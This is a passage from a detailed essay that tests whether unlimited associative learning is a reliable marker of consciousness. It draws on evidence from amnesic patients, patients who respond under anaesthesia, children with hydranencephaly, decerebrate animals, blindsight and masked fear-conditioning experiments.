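Damage to the other outer units seems to have the same kind of effect. A blind person can still hear, and a paralysed person can still feel an itch. H.M. had lost much of a structure that helps to assign value, and his reports of pain and hunger were abnormal, but he could enjoy a conversation. The simplest interpretation is that each of these units contributes some of the contents of experience, while the hub and its connections determine whether there is any experience. Nobody has shown this, however. Each patient lost one unit, or part of one, and a person who lost all of them might not remain conscious.

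*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* considers another possibility, that damage to the temporal lobes changes the learning rate of a single system rather than removing a separate part. In the prediction error model, with a reward of 1, a rate of 1% would raise the expectation to only 0.01 after one trial, but to about 0.63 after 100 and 0.95 after 300. Someone with such a rate could never remember a one-time event but could acquire a habit slowly, as E.P. did. A very high rate would also cause problems, because each new trial would erase most of what the earlier ones had taught, and the study's own experiment suggests that amnesic patients learn quickly. On this account, the architecture would be complete but its learning rate would be badly set. Clark and Squire's result is hard to explain this way, though, because the same patients learned delay conditioning at a normal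 rate and did not learn trace conditioning at all. Different tasks would need different rates, which would make it unclear whether there is only one system.

### What "accessible to UAL" can mean when nothing is learned

A patient who hears a tone but can't learn what it predicts fits Birch and colleagues' central prediction only if "accessible to UAL" is read in the weaker sense, as meaning that the tone reaches the mechanisms behind UAL. Their explanation of the prediction supports this reading, because they say a stimulus that doesn't reach these mechanisms will be neither experienced nor accessible.

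In this patient, the mechanisms no longer make UAL possible, so it would be odd to say that the tone can be learned through UAL because it reaches them. A defender could say that the tone reaches the parts that remain, but would then have to say which parts matter. If the answer is "whichever parts experience depends on", the prediction becomes true by definition, because it would mean only that people experience a stimulus when it reaches the parts that produce experience.

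The prediction becomes testable again if a defender specifies the parts in advance and measures them without relying on long-term learning. For example, the defender could count a tone as accessible if the patient can combine it with a light shown at the same moment, treat the pair as good or bad, and choose an action on that basis within five seconds. A patient who did all this would have access to the tone by that definition, even if she later remembered nothing. If a patient reported hearing the tone but could do none of these things, that would be a counterexample to the prediction.

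This would also affect their prediction that the neural signatures of experiencing a stimulus will also be signatures of its accessibility to UAL. Suppose a patient's brain responds to the tone with the same activity that accompanies hearing it in healthy people. If accessibility means learning, the prediction fails because the activity occurs without accessibility, but it may well be right if accessibility means use within a few seconds.

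A defender who accepts the weaker meaning must also accept that learning is only one way to show that a stimulus was accessible, and a slow one. An animal that fails a learning test might still pass a test of whether it can use the stimulus immediately, so the tester would need to give both tests.

### Which kind of learning is missing

Amnesic patients show consciousness without lasting declarative learning, but they still learn in other ways. They acquire delay conditioning and, with enough trials, habits. H.M. improved at mirror drawing. One of Daum and colleagues' patients, who had done a similar task three months before, blinked at the tone unusually often from the start, although he remembered only that he had been in the laboratory for some tests. All of the patients could also hold a question in mind long enough to answer it.

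This result is compatible with UAL as a positive marker but does not support the theory, because the patients mostly keep the limited kind of learning that UAL's defenders say can occur without experience. Nobody would cite a bee that could do only what E.P. could do as an example of UAL.

Some conscious people lack even part of this limited learning. Catherine Myers and colleagues reported in 2001 that people with amnesia from a burst artery near the front of the brain had difficulty with delay conditioning, which patients with hippocampal damage learn normally. The two groups may look alike in conversation, since both forget what someone has just told them. A tester who recruits "amnesic patients" without checking where the damage is could therefore find either normal or impaired conditioning, depending on which patients take part.

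No patient is likely to show consciousness without any retention, because reporting an experience takes some memory. To answer "What do you hear?", a person has to remember the question and the sound for a second or two. If someone's memory lasted only a tenth of a second, she could not finish a sentence about her experience, and nobody could tell from her silence whether she was having any. Reports from people with amnesia can therefore show that experience doesn't need memories that last for minutes, but not whether it needs memory that lasts for a moment.

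## Checking people under sedation or with little cortex

Amnesia after brain damage is usually permanent and varies from patient to patient. Anaesthetic drugs can block new memories for an hour or two in people with healthy brains. If these people have experiences during that time, they are another example of consciousness without lasting memory, but without brain damage.

With light sedation, the evidence can be as good as it is for amnesia. A patient given midazolam before an endoscopy may chat with the nurse, wince and ask how much longer it will take, then remember none of it later. General anaesthesia is harder to assess because it is meant to remove experience as well as memory, and the patient usually can't speak.

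*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* distinguishes three things that sedation seems to take away together: consciousness (experience of any kind), connectedness (experience of one's surroundings) and responsiveness (observable behaviour). Someone who is dreaming is conscious but disconnected, while someone who is awake but completely paralysed is connected but cannot respond.

### The isolated forearm technique

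Anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant along with the drug meant to make the patient unconscious. The relaxant paralyses her so that, for example, they can pass a breathing tube into her windpipe (intubation). It does not keep her unconscious, so a patient who woke up would look the same as one who was still unconscious.

Michael Tunstall described a way round this in 1977, for women having caesarean sections. After giving the anaesthetic, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to above the patient's blood pressure, so no blood can enter the forearm. The muscle relaxant then reaches the rest of the body but not that hand. Someone asks the patient to squeeze, and if she does, asks her to squeeze again if she is in pain. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018), a review of 22 studies, excluded random twitches and reflexes and counted a movement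 only if it followed an instruction or was a clear attempt to communicate.

Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used the technique with 260 adults at six sites. Twelve (4.6%) responded after intubation, and five of the 12 signalled pain. Half of those who responded had signs of bodily stress, compared with 2.4% of the others. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

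Those who responded were on average 12 years younger than those who did not. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, therefore tested people aged 18 to 40. Of the 338 who completed the study, 37 (11%) responded: 31 of the 232 women and 6 of the 106 men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), nobody remembered the commands, though one person clearly recalled the surgery.

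In the studies that Linassi and colleagues reviewed, 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. That total includes the 260 patients from 2017, without whom the rate would be about 44%. Much of the difference between studies probably comes from the drugs. Two anaesthetists who did not know the results judged 16 of the 34 drug combinations too light. In Lennertz and colleagues' study, patients who received anaesthetic continuously until intubation had less than half the odds of responding. The one-in-ten rate therefore applies to young adults in the minutes around intubation, not to whole operations.

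### Why a blank memory is weak evidence

Researchers asked 485 of the patients in Linassi and colleagues' review what they remembered. Added up across studies, 203 of these patients had responded during anaesthesia, but only 30 remembered anything of the surgery. At least 173 of the 203 who responded (85%) had therefore forgotten. In one study of caesarean sections, 29 of 30 women responded and none of them remembered it.

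Given these numbers, a tester should conclude little from the fact that a patient remembers nothing. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient was responsive during an operation. If 85% of responsive patients forget, and unresponsive patients never remember anything, then finding that this patient remembers nothing should lower the tester's estimate only to about 8.6%.

Surveys that depend on memory also find far fewer cases. The UK's fifth National Audit Project, which collected reports of accidental awareness during anaesthesia, found about one case for every 8,000 patients who had muscle relaxants (Pandit, 2025, *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*). The rate of hand responses in 2017 was about one in 22. The two rates are not directly comparable because the patients and methods differed, but forgetting could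 explain much of the gap.

People also forget pain they felt before the anaesthetic took full effect. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, often stings as it enters the vein. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, a pilot study, many patients showed signs of pain during the injection, but only about 10% recalled it the next day. Those who recalled it typically rated it 7 out of 10. How a patient behaved during the injection did not reliably predict whether she would remember the pain.

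Research on mice suggests that drugs can affect memory and experience separately. This weakens one possible explanation, that anything strong enough to block memory also dulls experience. The anaesthetic etomidate still sedates mice that lack one component of a brain receptor (the alpha-5 subunit of the GABA-A receptor), but it no longer impairs their memory. In people, the combination of midazolam and the painkiller alfentanil also seems to separate the two effects. In a 1993 study of the combination, 23 of 32 patients responded to commands during surgery, but only three remembered anything. The study described the result as "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

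Failing to squeeze a hand does not prove that a patient is unconscious either. Linassi and colleagues point out that she may hear the instruction but be too weak to move, particularly if the free hand is not her dominant one. She may also be dreaming. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers interviewed volunteers about the time they had just spent unresponsive. Four of 11 people given propofol, 5 of 11 given sevoflurane and 15 of 18 given dexmedetomidine reported dreams or similar experiences. None described anything happening in the room.

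The volunteers who reported nothing may have had no experiences, or may have forgotten them within minutes. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* rightly concludes that a missing memory in such cases shows amnesia but doesn't show that the person was unconscious.

### Whether a squeeze shows experience

A patient who squeezes twice because she is in pain has apparently understood a sentence, checked how she feels and chosen between two responses. *Making brain monitoring routine* notes that following a command requires some working cortex, while spinal reflexes can produce much of the movement that surgery provokes. But it leaves open what these patients experience.

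To check whether people understood the command, Lennertz and colleagues also gave them a nonsense statement. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 5% of the time. If only those 13 count as having understood, the rate falls from 11% to about 4%. That criterion may be too strict, because a frightened, half-awake patient might squeeze in response to any voice, hoping for help.

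Pandit has doubts because patients in these studies move when told to but rarely otherwise, whereas someone who woke up during an operation with one hand free might be expected to wave it. By contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant may move when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies of 300 such patients in total, none moved on command.

Pandit explains this by noting that the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the effects of its own movements. When a relaxant blocks a movement, the predicted sensations don't follow, and he suggests that this mismatch rouses the cortex. Complete paralysis would rouse it most, which might explain why awareness during anaesthesia is much more common, and more traumatic, when patients have had relaxants. With one hand free, the mismatch would be smaller, leaving patients alert enough to follow a command but not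 distressed.

If he is right, the relaxant partly creates the state that the technique detects, so the results may not apply to patients who have had no relaxant. But the patients who squeeze could still be experiencing something, since most theories would expect a conscious person to have a roused cortex. There is also a simpler explanation for why they otherwise keep still. Anaesthetists usually tell them beforehand that they will hear commands but don't ask them to signal if they wake up, and a heavily drugged person may do little on her own initiative.

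So a squeeze is good evidence of experience, but not as good as conversation, because it gives the anaesthetist only a yes or a no. Someone examining an amnesic patient can ask what a pain is like, where it is and whether it is getting worse.

The evidence about learning is weaker still. Forgetting a command is a failure of declarative memory, and none of these studies tested whether patients could learn across a gap or revise the value of a stimulus while they were responsive. A patient might have learned something during those minutes and lost it later. *General Anesthesia* also allows that she might keep an implicit memory, which affects her behaviour without her recalling it. These patients show that asking about memories afterwards can miss experience, but not yet that someone can be conscious while unable to do what UAL requires.

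### Children born without most of the cortex

Anaesthesia changes how the brain works but leaves its structure in place, whereas in hydranencephaly most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing and fluid fills the space. *Unveiling what is absent within* reports that the condition occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births. According to *A rare variation of hydranencephaly*, the usual explanation is that a blockage of the carotid arteries before birth deprives the hemispheres of blood. The brainstem, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum usually survive.

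Affected newborns may look healthy at first. *Hydranencephaly* reports that their limb movements and their sucking and swallowing reflexes are usually normal, but that severe floppiness, irritability and seizures appear within days. Many die in infancy, though survival past the age of five is becoming more common. A tester who saw only their first-day reflexes could not tell these babies from others, which is a reason not to treat such reflexes as evidence of experience.

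The evidence for consciousness comes from older children. Bjorn Merker, a neuroscientist in Sweden, drew on his own observations in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), and *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes them at length. In 2003 he joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their emails and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and filmed four hours of video. His impressions agreed with those of Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who had examined four such children and judged all of them conscious by ordinary neurological criteria.

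Merker described children who smiled and laughed when they were pleased, fussed and arched their backs when they were not, and preferred familiar people, toys and tunes. Some used switches to turn on a favourite toy or kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise. He presumed that they had learned what their actions would do.

The kicking resembles Rovee-Collier's mobile task, but she first counted how much each baby kicked, and no one did that here. Without that baseline, we can't distinguish a child who has learned to make the noise from one who enjoys it and happens to kick a lot. A researcher could check by connecting the trinkets only on some days and having people count the kicks on video without knowing which days those were. Even a clear success would show only simple instrumental learning, which is much less than UAL.

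Preferences for familiar people are somewhat better evidence that these children retain something, since a child must have become familiar with a voice to prefer it. But this evidence too depends largely on carers' reports. Carers know the child's expressions better than any visitor, but they also have strong reasons to hope that a smile means pleasure. In 2014 Barb Aleman and Merker published a survey of more families. A survey can show how common a behaviour is, but not whether carers interpret it correctly.

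Another objection is that some cortex often remains. Part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, may survive, and a rim of preserved cortex may cause some of the seizures. A child who seems to enjoy music might be using that remnant. To answer this, researchers would need to compare the observations with scans of each child and check whether the children with the least cortex behaved much like the others. If behaviour did not vary with the amount of remaining cortex, a small remnant would be less likely to matter, though scans can't rule it out.

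Other critics accept the observations but not what Merker infers from them. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees that the midbrain is crucial for wakefulness but thinks subjective experience depends on the thalamus and cortex working together. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing these children do seems to require reflective consciousness. That is probably true but doesn't matter here, because someone can be in pain without reflecting on it. Coenen's objection is more serious, because a child who is awake and responsive might still experience nothing.

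The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposed looking for sleep phases such as REM and non-REM in these children as a sign that they have experiences. But the brainstem generates much of REM sleep, so finding it would mostly show that the brainstem works. As with newborns, nobody has an independent way to find out what these children feel.

### Merker's midbrain account

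Merker's theory explains how a brain without a cortex could support experience. An animal that moves around has to decide which object to deal with, what to do about it and which of its needs matters most. These decisions depend on one another. If a thirsty deer drinking at a pool notices a wolf, safety becomes its most urgent need, which changes both the object it should deal with and what it should do. Merker argues that an animal chooses best if it makes all three decisions together, and that vertebrates do this in real time in the upper brainstem, including the midbrain.

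Closer to Truth's summary of the theory, *Merker's Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, says that this region maintains a simulation of the body inside a simulation of the surrounding world, centred on a point of view and influenced by the animal's needs. Merker thinks that this is enough for basic experience, and that the cortex adds detail to it. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* says that if he is right, virtually all vertebrates would be conscious, because they have similar brainstems, and doctors could no longer assume that children with hydranencephaly don't need pain relief during invasive procedures.

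This hub does much of what the central association unit does in the UAL architecture, since it combines perception, value and action. The main difference is that the midbrain can select a target without having stored any memory of it, so on Merker's account a creature could have experiences while learning very little. Birch and colleagues say that his theory is compatible with theirs, because a brain that meets their longer list of conditions would also meet his shorter one. His theory is compatible with their claim that the UAL architecture is sufficient for experience. But if Merker is right, failing a UAL test would be even weaker evidence that a vertebrate lacks experience, and consciousness could have evolved well before UAL.

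The children also make it harder for UAL's defenders to say where the hub is. If the neocortex took over much of the integration in mammals, as Zacks and Jablonka suggest, these children lack most of the hub. If Bronfman and colleagues are right that the children still have the mechanisms supporting UAL, the midbrain must either serve as a hub in humans too or take over when a brain develops without a cortex. Either is possible, but showing it would require a test that does not depend on learning.

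Mason and Lavery assume that mammals without a cerebrum are unconscious. If Merker is right, learning in these animals is not evidence of learning without consciousness. The observations of children are too weak to settle the question, but they make the assumption doubtful.

The table ranks the groups from strongest to weakest as examples of consciousness without UAL-type learning. The middle two are close because responsive patients give better evidence of experience, while researchers have tested newborns' learning more directly.

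| Group | Evidence of consciousness | Learning lost or not shown | Learning kept | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with amnesia | They describe their experiences as they have them | Lasting declarative memory; trace conditioning | Delay conditioning; slow, rigid habits | The damage varies, and healthy adults may solve the tasks by remembering a rule |
| Patients who respond under anaesthesia | They squeeze a hand on request, some to signal pain | Most do not recall it afterwards | Possibly implicit memories | A squeeze is a very limited report, and nobody tested the features of UAL |
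| Newborns | Cortical responses to pain; selective attention | Second-order conditioning and revaluation not shown | Delay conditioning, even during sleep | They cannot report, and none has taken a full test of UAL |
| Children with hydranencephaly | Expressions of pleasure and distress; preferences | No feature of UAL clearly shown | Apparent recognition of familiar people; possibly simple instrumental learning | Carers may misread behaviour, some cortex may remain, and controlled learning tests are lacking |

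## Checking for the opposite error: learning without awareness

Conscious people who fail a learning test leave UAL standing as a positive marker. A creature that passed without having any experience would not.

The idea that people can learn without awareness is about a century old, and it covers three situations that are easy to confuse. A poker player might learn to fold whenever a certain opponent has a strong hand, because the opponent scratches his ear each time. If the player sees the scratching but hasn't noticed that it goes with good cards, he is unaware of the rule. If the movement is too quick for him to see, he is unaware of the stimulus. In both cases he is awake and sees the cards and the table. In the third situation, the learner would have no experience at all, such as a spinal cord with no connection to a brain.

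Learning by an unconscious subject would be direct evidence against the marker. Learning from an unseen stimulus would be evidence against the prediction that a learner must experience a stimulus to use it for UAL. Learning a rule without noticing it is evidence against neither, because the player may still need to see the ear to learn about it.

### Spinal cords and animals without a forebrain

Rats can learn with the part of the spinal cord below a complete cut. Birch describes experiments by Grau and colleagues in which rats got shocks to legs whose nerves no longer had any route to the brain. Mason and Lavery report that such rats learn to hold a leg up for longer to avoid the shock, and that after learning with one leg they learn faster with the other. When a cat with a severed spinal cord bumps its hind leg into an obstacle, it soon starts to lift that leg higher.

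As Birch points out, this is far from UAL. The shock is a simple stimulus that already triggers a reflex, and the learning is first-order. Mason and Lavery reserve the word "operant" for learning an arbitrary action outside the animal's natural repertoire. Holding a leg up for longer only adjusts a reflex, and there is no evidence that a spinal cord can learn an arbitrary action of that kind.

Decerebrate animals, which have lost the cerebral hemispheres, the hippocampus and the thalamus, learn much more. A decerebrate rat placed head-down on a slope shifts its position, as a normal rat does, but stops if each shift brings a shock to the tail. Decerebrate pigeons learn to peck a key for food and to use a light that signals whether pecking will produce it. Decerebrate guinea pigs have shown trace conditioning. Decerebrate cats slowly learned that one of two tones predicted a shock, and when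 the experimenters swapped the tones, they learned the reversal too.

The guinea pigs and the cats matter most, because the guinea pigs showed trace conditioning, which is on the UAL list, and the cats showed reversal, which is a form of revaluation. Neither animal showed every ability on the list, but Birch and colleagues have themselves relied on evidence about single abilities.

Simple error correction would eventually produce the cats' reversal, though, so the reversal is weaker evidence of flexible revaluation than it seems. Suppose a cat fully expects a shock after the high tone and none after the low tone, and each trial corrects 10% of the error. After the swap, its expectation for the high tone falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.81, while its expectation for the low tone rises from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.19. After seven trials with each tone, the cat expects a shock more after the low tone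 than after the high one, without having registered that the tones swapped roles. Better evidence would be a cat that reversed faster each time the experimenters swapped the tones.

If Merker's theory is right, decerebrate animals that keep part of the midbrain may be conscious. But according to Mason and Lavery, the cats in these experiments had lost the midbrain as well, so even his theory gives little reason to think they were conscious.

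Mason and Lavery also describe decerebrate rats that never learned to escape a water tank by climbing onto a platform, although rats missing only the cortex did learn this. Operant learning might need the thalamus or nearby structures, or rats without them might have trouble finding the platform.

### Learning in blindsight

People with blindsight can learn to fear a signal they report not seeing. Åsli and Flaten (2012), in *In the Blink of an Eye*, describe a patient blinded by damage to the visual cortex on both sides. Almost everyone blinks at a sudden noise, and blinks harder when frightened. After fear conditioning with a visual signal, the signal made this startle response stronger in the patient.

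UAL's defenders expect simple conditioning of this kind to still occur without conscious experience. But in 2020 they predicted that trace conditioning, in which there is a gap between the cue and the outcome, would fail when the cue fell in the blind part of the visual field. Mason and Lavery cite an experiment that seems to contradict this prediction. Macaques with damage to the visual cortex learned that a cue in the blind region predicted juice, even when there was a gap before the juice.

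The contradiction holds only if the monkeys did not see the cue. Mason and Lavery say that monkeys with blindsight, like people, report sensing nothing. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* adds evidence from eye movements. The monkeys had to find a hidden location by looking around, and a visual signal appeared when they found it. If the signal appeared in the healthy part of the visual field, they stopped searching and looked away. If it appeared in the damaged part, they seemed to go on searching in and around the right place, as if they had not noticed the signal. But they may instead have seen something faint and not trusted it.

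Information also lasts only a limited time in blindsight. People with the condition can open their fingers to the right width for an object they report not seeing, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it appears. They may be able to learn across short gaps but not long ones, which researchers could test by gradually lengthening the gap.

### Fear of pictures that people do not see

In healthy people, experimenters can hide a picture by masking it. They can also show the picture to one eye while flashing bright, changing patterns at the other, which can keep it out of awareness for several seconds. Most of these experiments pair a hidden picture with a mild electric shock and measure how much people sweat.

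In an early example, *Nonconscious associative learning* (Esteves, Parra and colleagues, 1994) paired a masked angry face with a shock and a masked happy face with nothing. People later sweated more in response to the angry face. Many researchers suspected that evolution had prepared humans to fear angry faces, snakes and spiders, so *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues, 2014) used snakes and wallabies. People learned to fear both animals without seeing them.

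Raio, Carmel and colleagues' *Nonconscious fear is quickly acquired but swiftly forgotten* (2012) compared learning with and without awareness of pictures. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear study reveals mental processes* (2012), the researchers measured the sweat on people's fingertips as groups of them looked at pictures. People who were unaware of the threatening picture quickly began to respond to it but soon stopped, while those who were aware of it took longer to become afraid and their fear lasted.

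A brief effect early in a session needs to be replicated, because a researcher who can look for a difference at any point in the session will sometimes find one by chance. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* found the same pattern. People learned to fear unseen neutral pictures within a few trials, and the fear faded soon after the shocks stopped. They learned this from coarse, blurred pictures, whereas people who could see the pictures learned from either blurred or finely detailed ones.

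The blurring is relevant to whether unseen pictures count as compound stimuli. A picture of a wallaby has many features, but someone could learn to fear the hidden picture by responding to a single dark patch. To show learning about a compound, an experimenter would need hidden pictures that combine the same parts in different ways, with only one combination predicting the shock.

Researchers disagree about how robust this learning is. *Can Non-Consciously Perceived Conditioned Fear be Generalized to Consciously Presented Concept Stimulus?* reports that when people learned to fear neutral stimuli without seeing them, the fear resisted extinction when they later saw the stimuli. This is hard to reconcile with fear that fades within minutes. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear-Conditioned Faces* found that the visual cortex responded no differently to unseen faces that people had learned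 to fear. It says deeper parts of the brain might still distinguish them, but mentions the objection that earlier signs of this in the amygdala came from participants who could see a little.

Experiments with visible pictures give that objection some weight. In Tabbert et al. (2011), people who had not noticed which picture was the threatening one did not sweat more when they saw it, although their amygdala responded to it. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (2014) likewise found that sweating depended on consciously telling threat from safety, while startle did not. If people who see the pictures clearly don't sweat more at the threatening one until they know the rule, it is odd that people who don't see them do so within a few trials. Perhaps some participants in the hidden-picture experiments saw enough to work out the rule. Or perhaps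 seeing the pictures and thinking about them delays a faster, automatic kind of learning, which would fit the difference in timing that Raio and colleagues found.

### Arrows whose meaning changes

The clearest negative result comes from Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*. In their first experiment, 28 people pressed a left or right button as soon as an X appeared on that side of a screen. An arrow pointing left or right appeared just before the X. The arrow pointed to the correct side 75% of the time in one block of 100 trials, and only 25% in another. Each person did both blocks twice, once with easily visible arrows that lasted 400 milliseconds and once with arrows that lasted 33 milliseconds before a mask covered them.

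Hidden arrows that pointed the wrong way slowed people by about 9 milliseconds on average. But the size of this effect did not change between the blocks, so people kept following hidden arrows even in the block where the arrows were usually wrong. With visible arrows, the effect was much larger in the block where the arrows were usually right. In a later check, people guessed the direction of the hidden arrows correctly 50% of the time, which confirmed that they could not see them.

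Birch and colleagues cite this as evidence that reversal learning requires experience. That slightly overstates the result, because on average even the people who could see the arrows did not learn to reverse them. If they had, they would have responded faster when the arrow pointed away from the X. Instead, misleading arrows stopped having any reliable effect, so most people had probably learned to ignore them.

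The second experiment looked for subtler learning in another 28 people, half of whom saw the arrows. They moved their eyes to the target 612 times, in blocks where the arrow was right 50%, 69% or 88% of the time. Those who saw the arrows relied on them more when they were right more often and just after one had been right, but those with hidden arrows did neither. Seven of the 14 people in the hidden group could identify the arrows better than chance, and the group averaged 65%. This strengthens the result, because people failed to learn even though some of them could see a little, whereas it would normally ruin a study of unconscious processing.

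Travers and colleagues caution that people may have been learning from the hidden arrows too slowly for 100 trials to reveal it. E.P.'s habits would likewise have been invisible after 200 trials. Hidden arrows also deprive people of feedback, because someone who doesn't know that an arrow has made her expect the X on the left can't notice that her expectation was wrong.

Homan, Lau and colleagues (2021) found the opposite with fear in *Evidence for a minimal role of stimulus awareness in reversal of threat*. One of two suppressed images predicted a shock, and halfway through, the shock switched to the other image without warning. The 86 participants' sweating responses followed the change, and how well each person could see the images made no apparent difference. People may revise a sweating response without awareness more easily than they revise how they use an arrow to guide a response,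 but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Learning what to do

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, by Pessiglione and colleagues (2008), people had to find out which response would win money, unlike in Travers and colleagues' task. Pressing a button after one hidden symbol won money, and pressing it after another lost money. People could see whether they had won or lost, and they learned to press more often after the winning symbol.

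Later studies gave mixed results. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) found such learning only when people attended to the place where the hidden cue appeared. *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) found that learning was related to how well people could tell the cues apart, which suggests they learned because they could partly see them. Skora and colleagues (2021) reported that people did not learn instrumentally from stimuli they did not consciously see.

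*Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* replicated that failure and also recorded people's heartbeats. When people could see the cues, their hearts slowed after wrong choices but not after right ones. When the cues were hidden, their heartbeats showed no sign that their bodies distinguished wrong choices from right ones.

Even the positive results show a more limited kind of learning than they seem to. Mason and Lavery point out that the instructions had already told people about the button, so people only had to learn when to press it and didn't have to discover that pressing was worth trying. Mason and Lavery doubt that people could discover a new action from hidden cues alone.

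They also describe an experiment in which people apparently learned an action without realising it. Participants controlled the temperature of a surface against one hand, and the experimenters asked them to keep it steady. The apparatus was training them to do something else, such as tolerate more and more heat, and they learned to do so without knowing there was anything to learn. But they could feel the heat, so they were unaware only of the rule they were learning.

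### Trace conditioning since 1998

Most of the argument about trace conditioning also concerns unnoticed rules. Clark and Squire had concluded that trace conditioning requires people to know that the tone predicts the puff, but that delay conditioning does not. In 2002 Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reviewed the field and rejected the claim about delay conditioning, arguing that nearly every study had measured awareness in a way that tended to underestimate it. A participant who half-noticed the rule, or noticed it and then forgot, would count as unaware, and her learning would look automatic. According to Åsli and Flaten, there is much less dispute about whether trace conditioning needs awareness of the rule.

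Gabrielle Weidemann and colleagues supported the critics in 2016 with a design that ensured people attended to the stimuli. Participants did two reaction-time tasks, one with pictures and one with puffs of air to the eye. The experimenters then mixed the tasks so that one picture predicted the puff. Many participants responded to every picture and every puff without noticing the connection, and they did not learn to blink at the picture that predicted the puff. Telling people about the connection sharply increased their awareness and learning.

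If delay conditioning in humans also needs awareness of the rule, that requirement no longer distinguishes trace conditioning from it. But decerebrate animals and sleeping newborns can learn through delay conditioning, so it doesn't follow that delay conditioning is a marker of consciousness. A better conclusion is that healthy adults tend to work out the rule in delay tasks too.

Åsli and Flaten tried to avoid questionnaires by measuring how soon after a signal a person's startle response grows. After delay conditioning it grew within 30 to 100 milliseconds, too soon for deliberate thought to contribute. After trace conditioning with fear it took 1,500 milliseconds. But the speed of a response reflects how people use what they have learned, and doesn't show how they learned it. An experienced driver brakes before she has time to think, even though she once learned consciously what the pedal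 does.

Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, attribute Clark and Squire's result to distraction. They argue that participants who concentrated on the silent film shut out the tone, so they neither learned nor noticed anything. On this view, trace conditioning is too simple to need consciousness, and only animals that can concentrate on a task would fail at it when distracted. They suggest that a better marker might be whether an animal's success at trace conditioning depends on its attention. Their explanation has to account for the volunteers who watched the same film and learned delay conditioning without noticing the rule. Perhaps remembering a tone across a silent gap takes more attention than linking it to an overlapping puff of air.

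For UAL, it matters more whether trace conditioning can occur when people do not perceive the signal at all, and the evidence on this conflicts. In experiments by Knight and colleagues that Åsli and Flaten describe, people showed delay conditioning but not trace conditioning to tones too quiet to hear, as the 2020 prediction implies. Mason and Lavery list several studies in which people learned about hidden signals that ended before the outcome began, though they note that the researchers did not always call this trace conditioning.

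Some of those results may not show trace conditioning across an empty gap. When a mask covers a picture, the picture ends before the shock, but the person may keep seeing the mask until the shock arrives. The mask would then fill the gap, unlike the silence after a tone. Birch has also suggested that a more demanding version of trace conditioning, in which people learn how long the gap lasts, may still need awareness. An experiment could test both points by leaving the screen blank for a second or two after the mask and checking whether people's responses peak when the shock is due.

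### The regression problem

Many studies that report learning without awareness test how well each participant can see the hidden stimulus, drop those who can see it, and look for learning in the rest. Shanks has argued that this safeguard fails because of regression to the mean.

Suppose that people have to say whether a hidden arrow pointed left or right, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The group's mean accuracy is 0.60. The researcher keeps only the people who scored exactly 0.50 and calls them unaware. The test has a reliability of 0.5, which means that half of the variation in scores reflects real differences in what people can see and the other half is luck. The best estimate of these people's true accuracy is the group mean, plus the reliability multiplied by the distance between their score and that mean:

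0.60 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.55

So the "unaware" people are, on average, partly aware. Some of them saw nothing, but others would usually score above chance and were unlucky on this test. On a test with 24 trials, someone whose true accuracy is 0.60 will score 0.50 or less about one time in five. If these people then show a little learning, it may come from the little they saw.

A longer test helps but does not solve the problem. Doubling the number of trials would raise the reliability to about 0.67 and lower the estimate to 0.53, and quadrupling it would lower the estimate to 0.52. The estimate would reach 0.50 only if the test were perfectly reliable or the whole group performed at chance to begin with. As Travers and colleagues note, Vadillo and colleagues had demonstrated by 2015 that leaving out participants who saw the stimuli is not enough to show unconscious processing.

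Unreliable tests can also hide a real correlation between awareness and learning, which makes it hard to use a correlation as a safeguard. *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* found that neither people's reports of noticing regularities nor their ability to reproduce them predicted how much they had learned. This does not necessarily mean that the learning was independent of awareness. If the true correlation were 0.6 and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only about 0.3, and a study with 30 participants would miss it more often than not. The same caution applies to Homan and colleagues' finding that visibility made no difference to reversal.

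### How to run a sound experiment

The first requirement is to measure awareness while people are learning. In *Strong Conscious Cues Suppress Preferential Gaze Allocation to Unconscious Cues*, Alamia, Solopchuk and Zénon (2018) had people judge which way coloured dots were moving, when the colours sometimes indicated the direction. People learned to use the colours but did not report the connection in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have noticed the connection but forgotten it by then.

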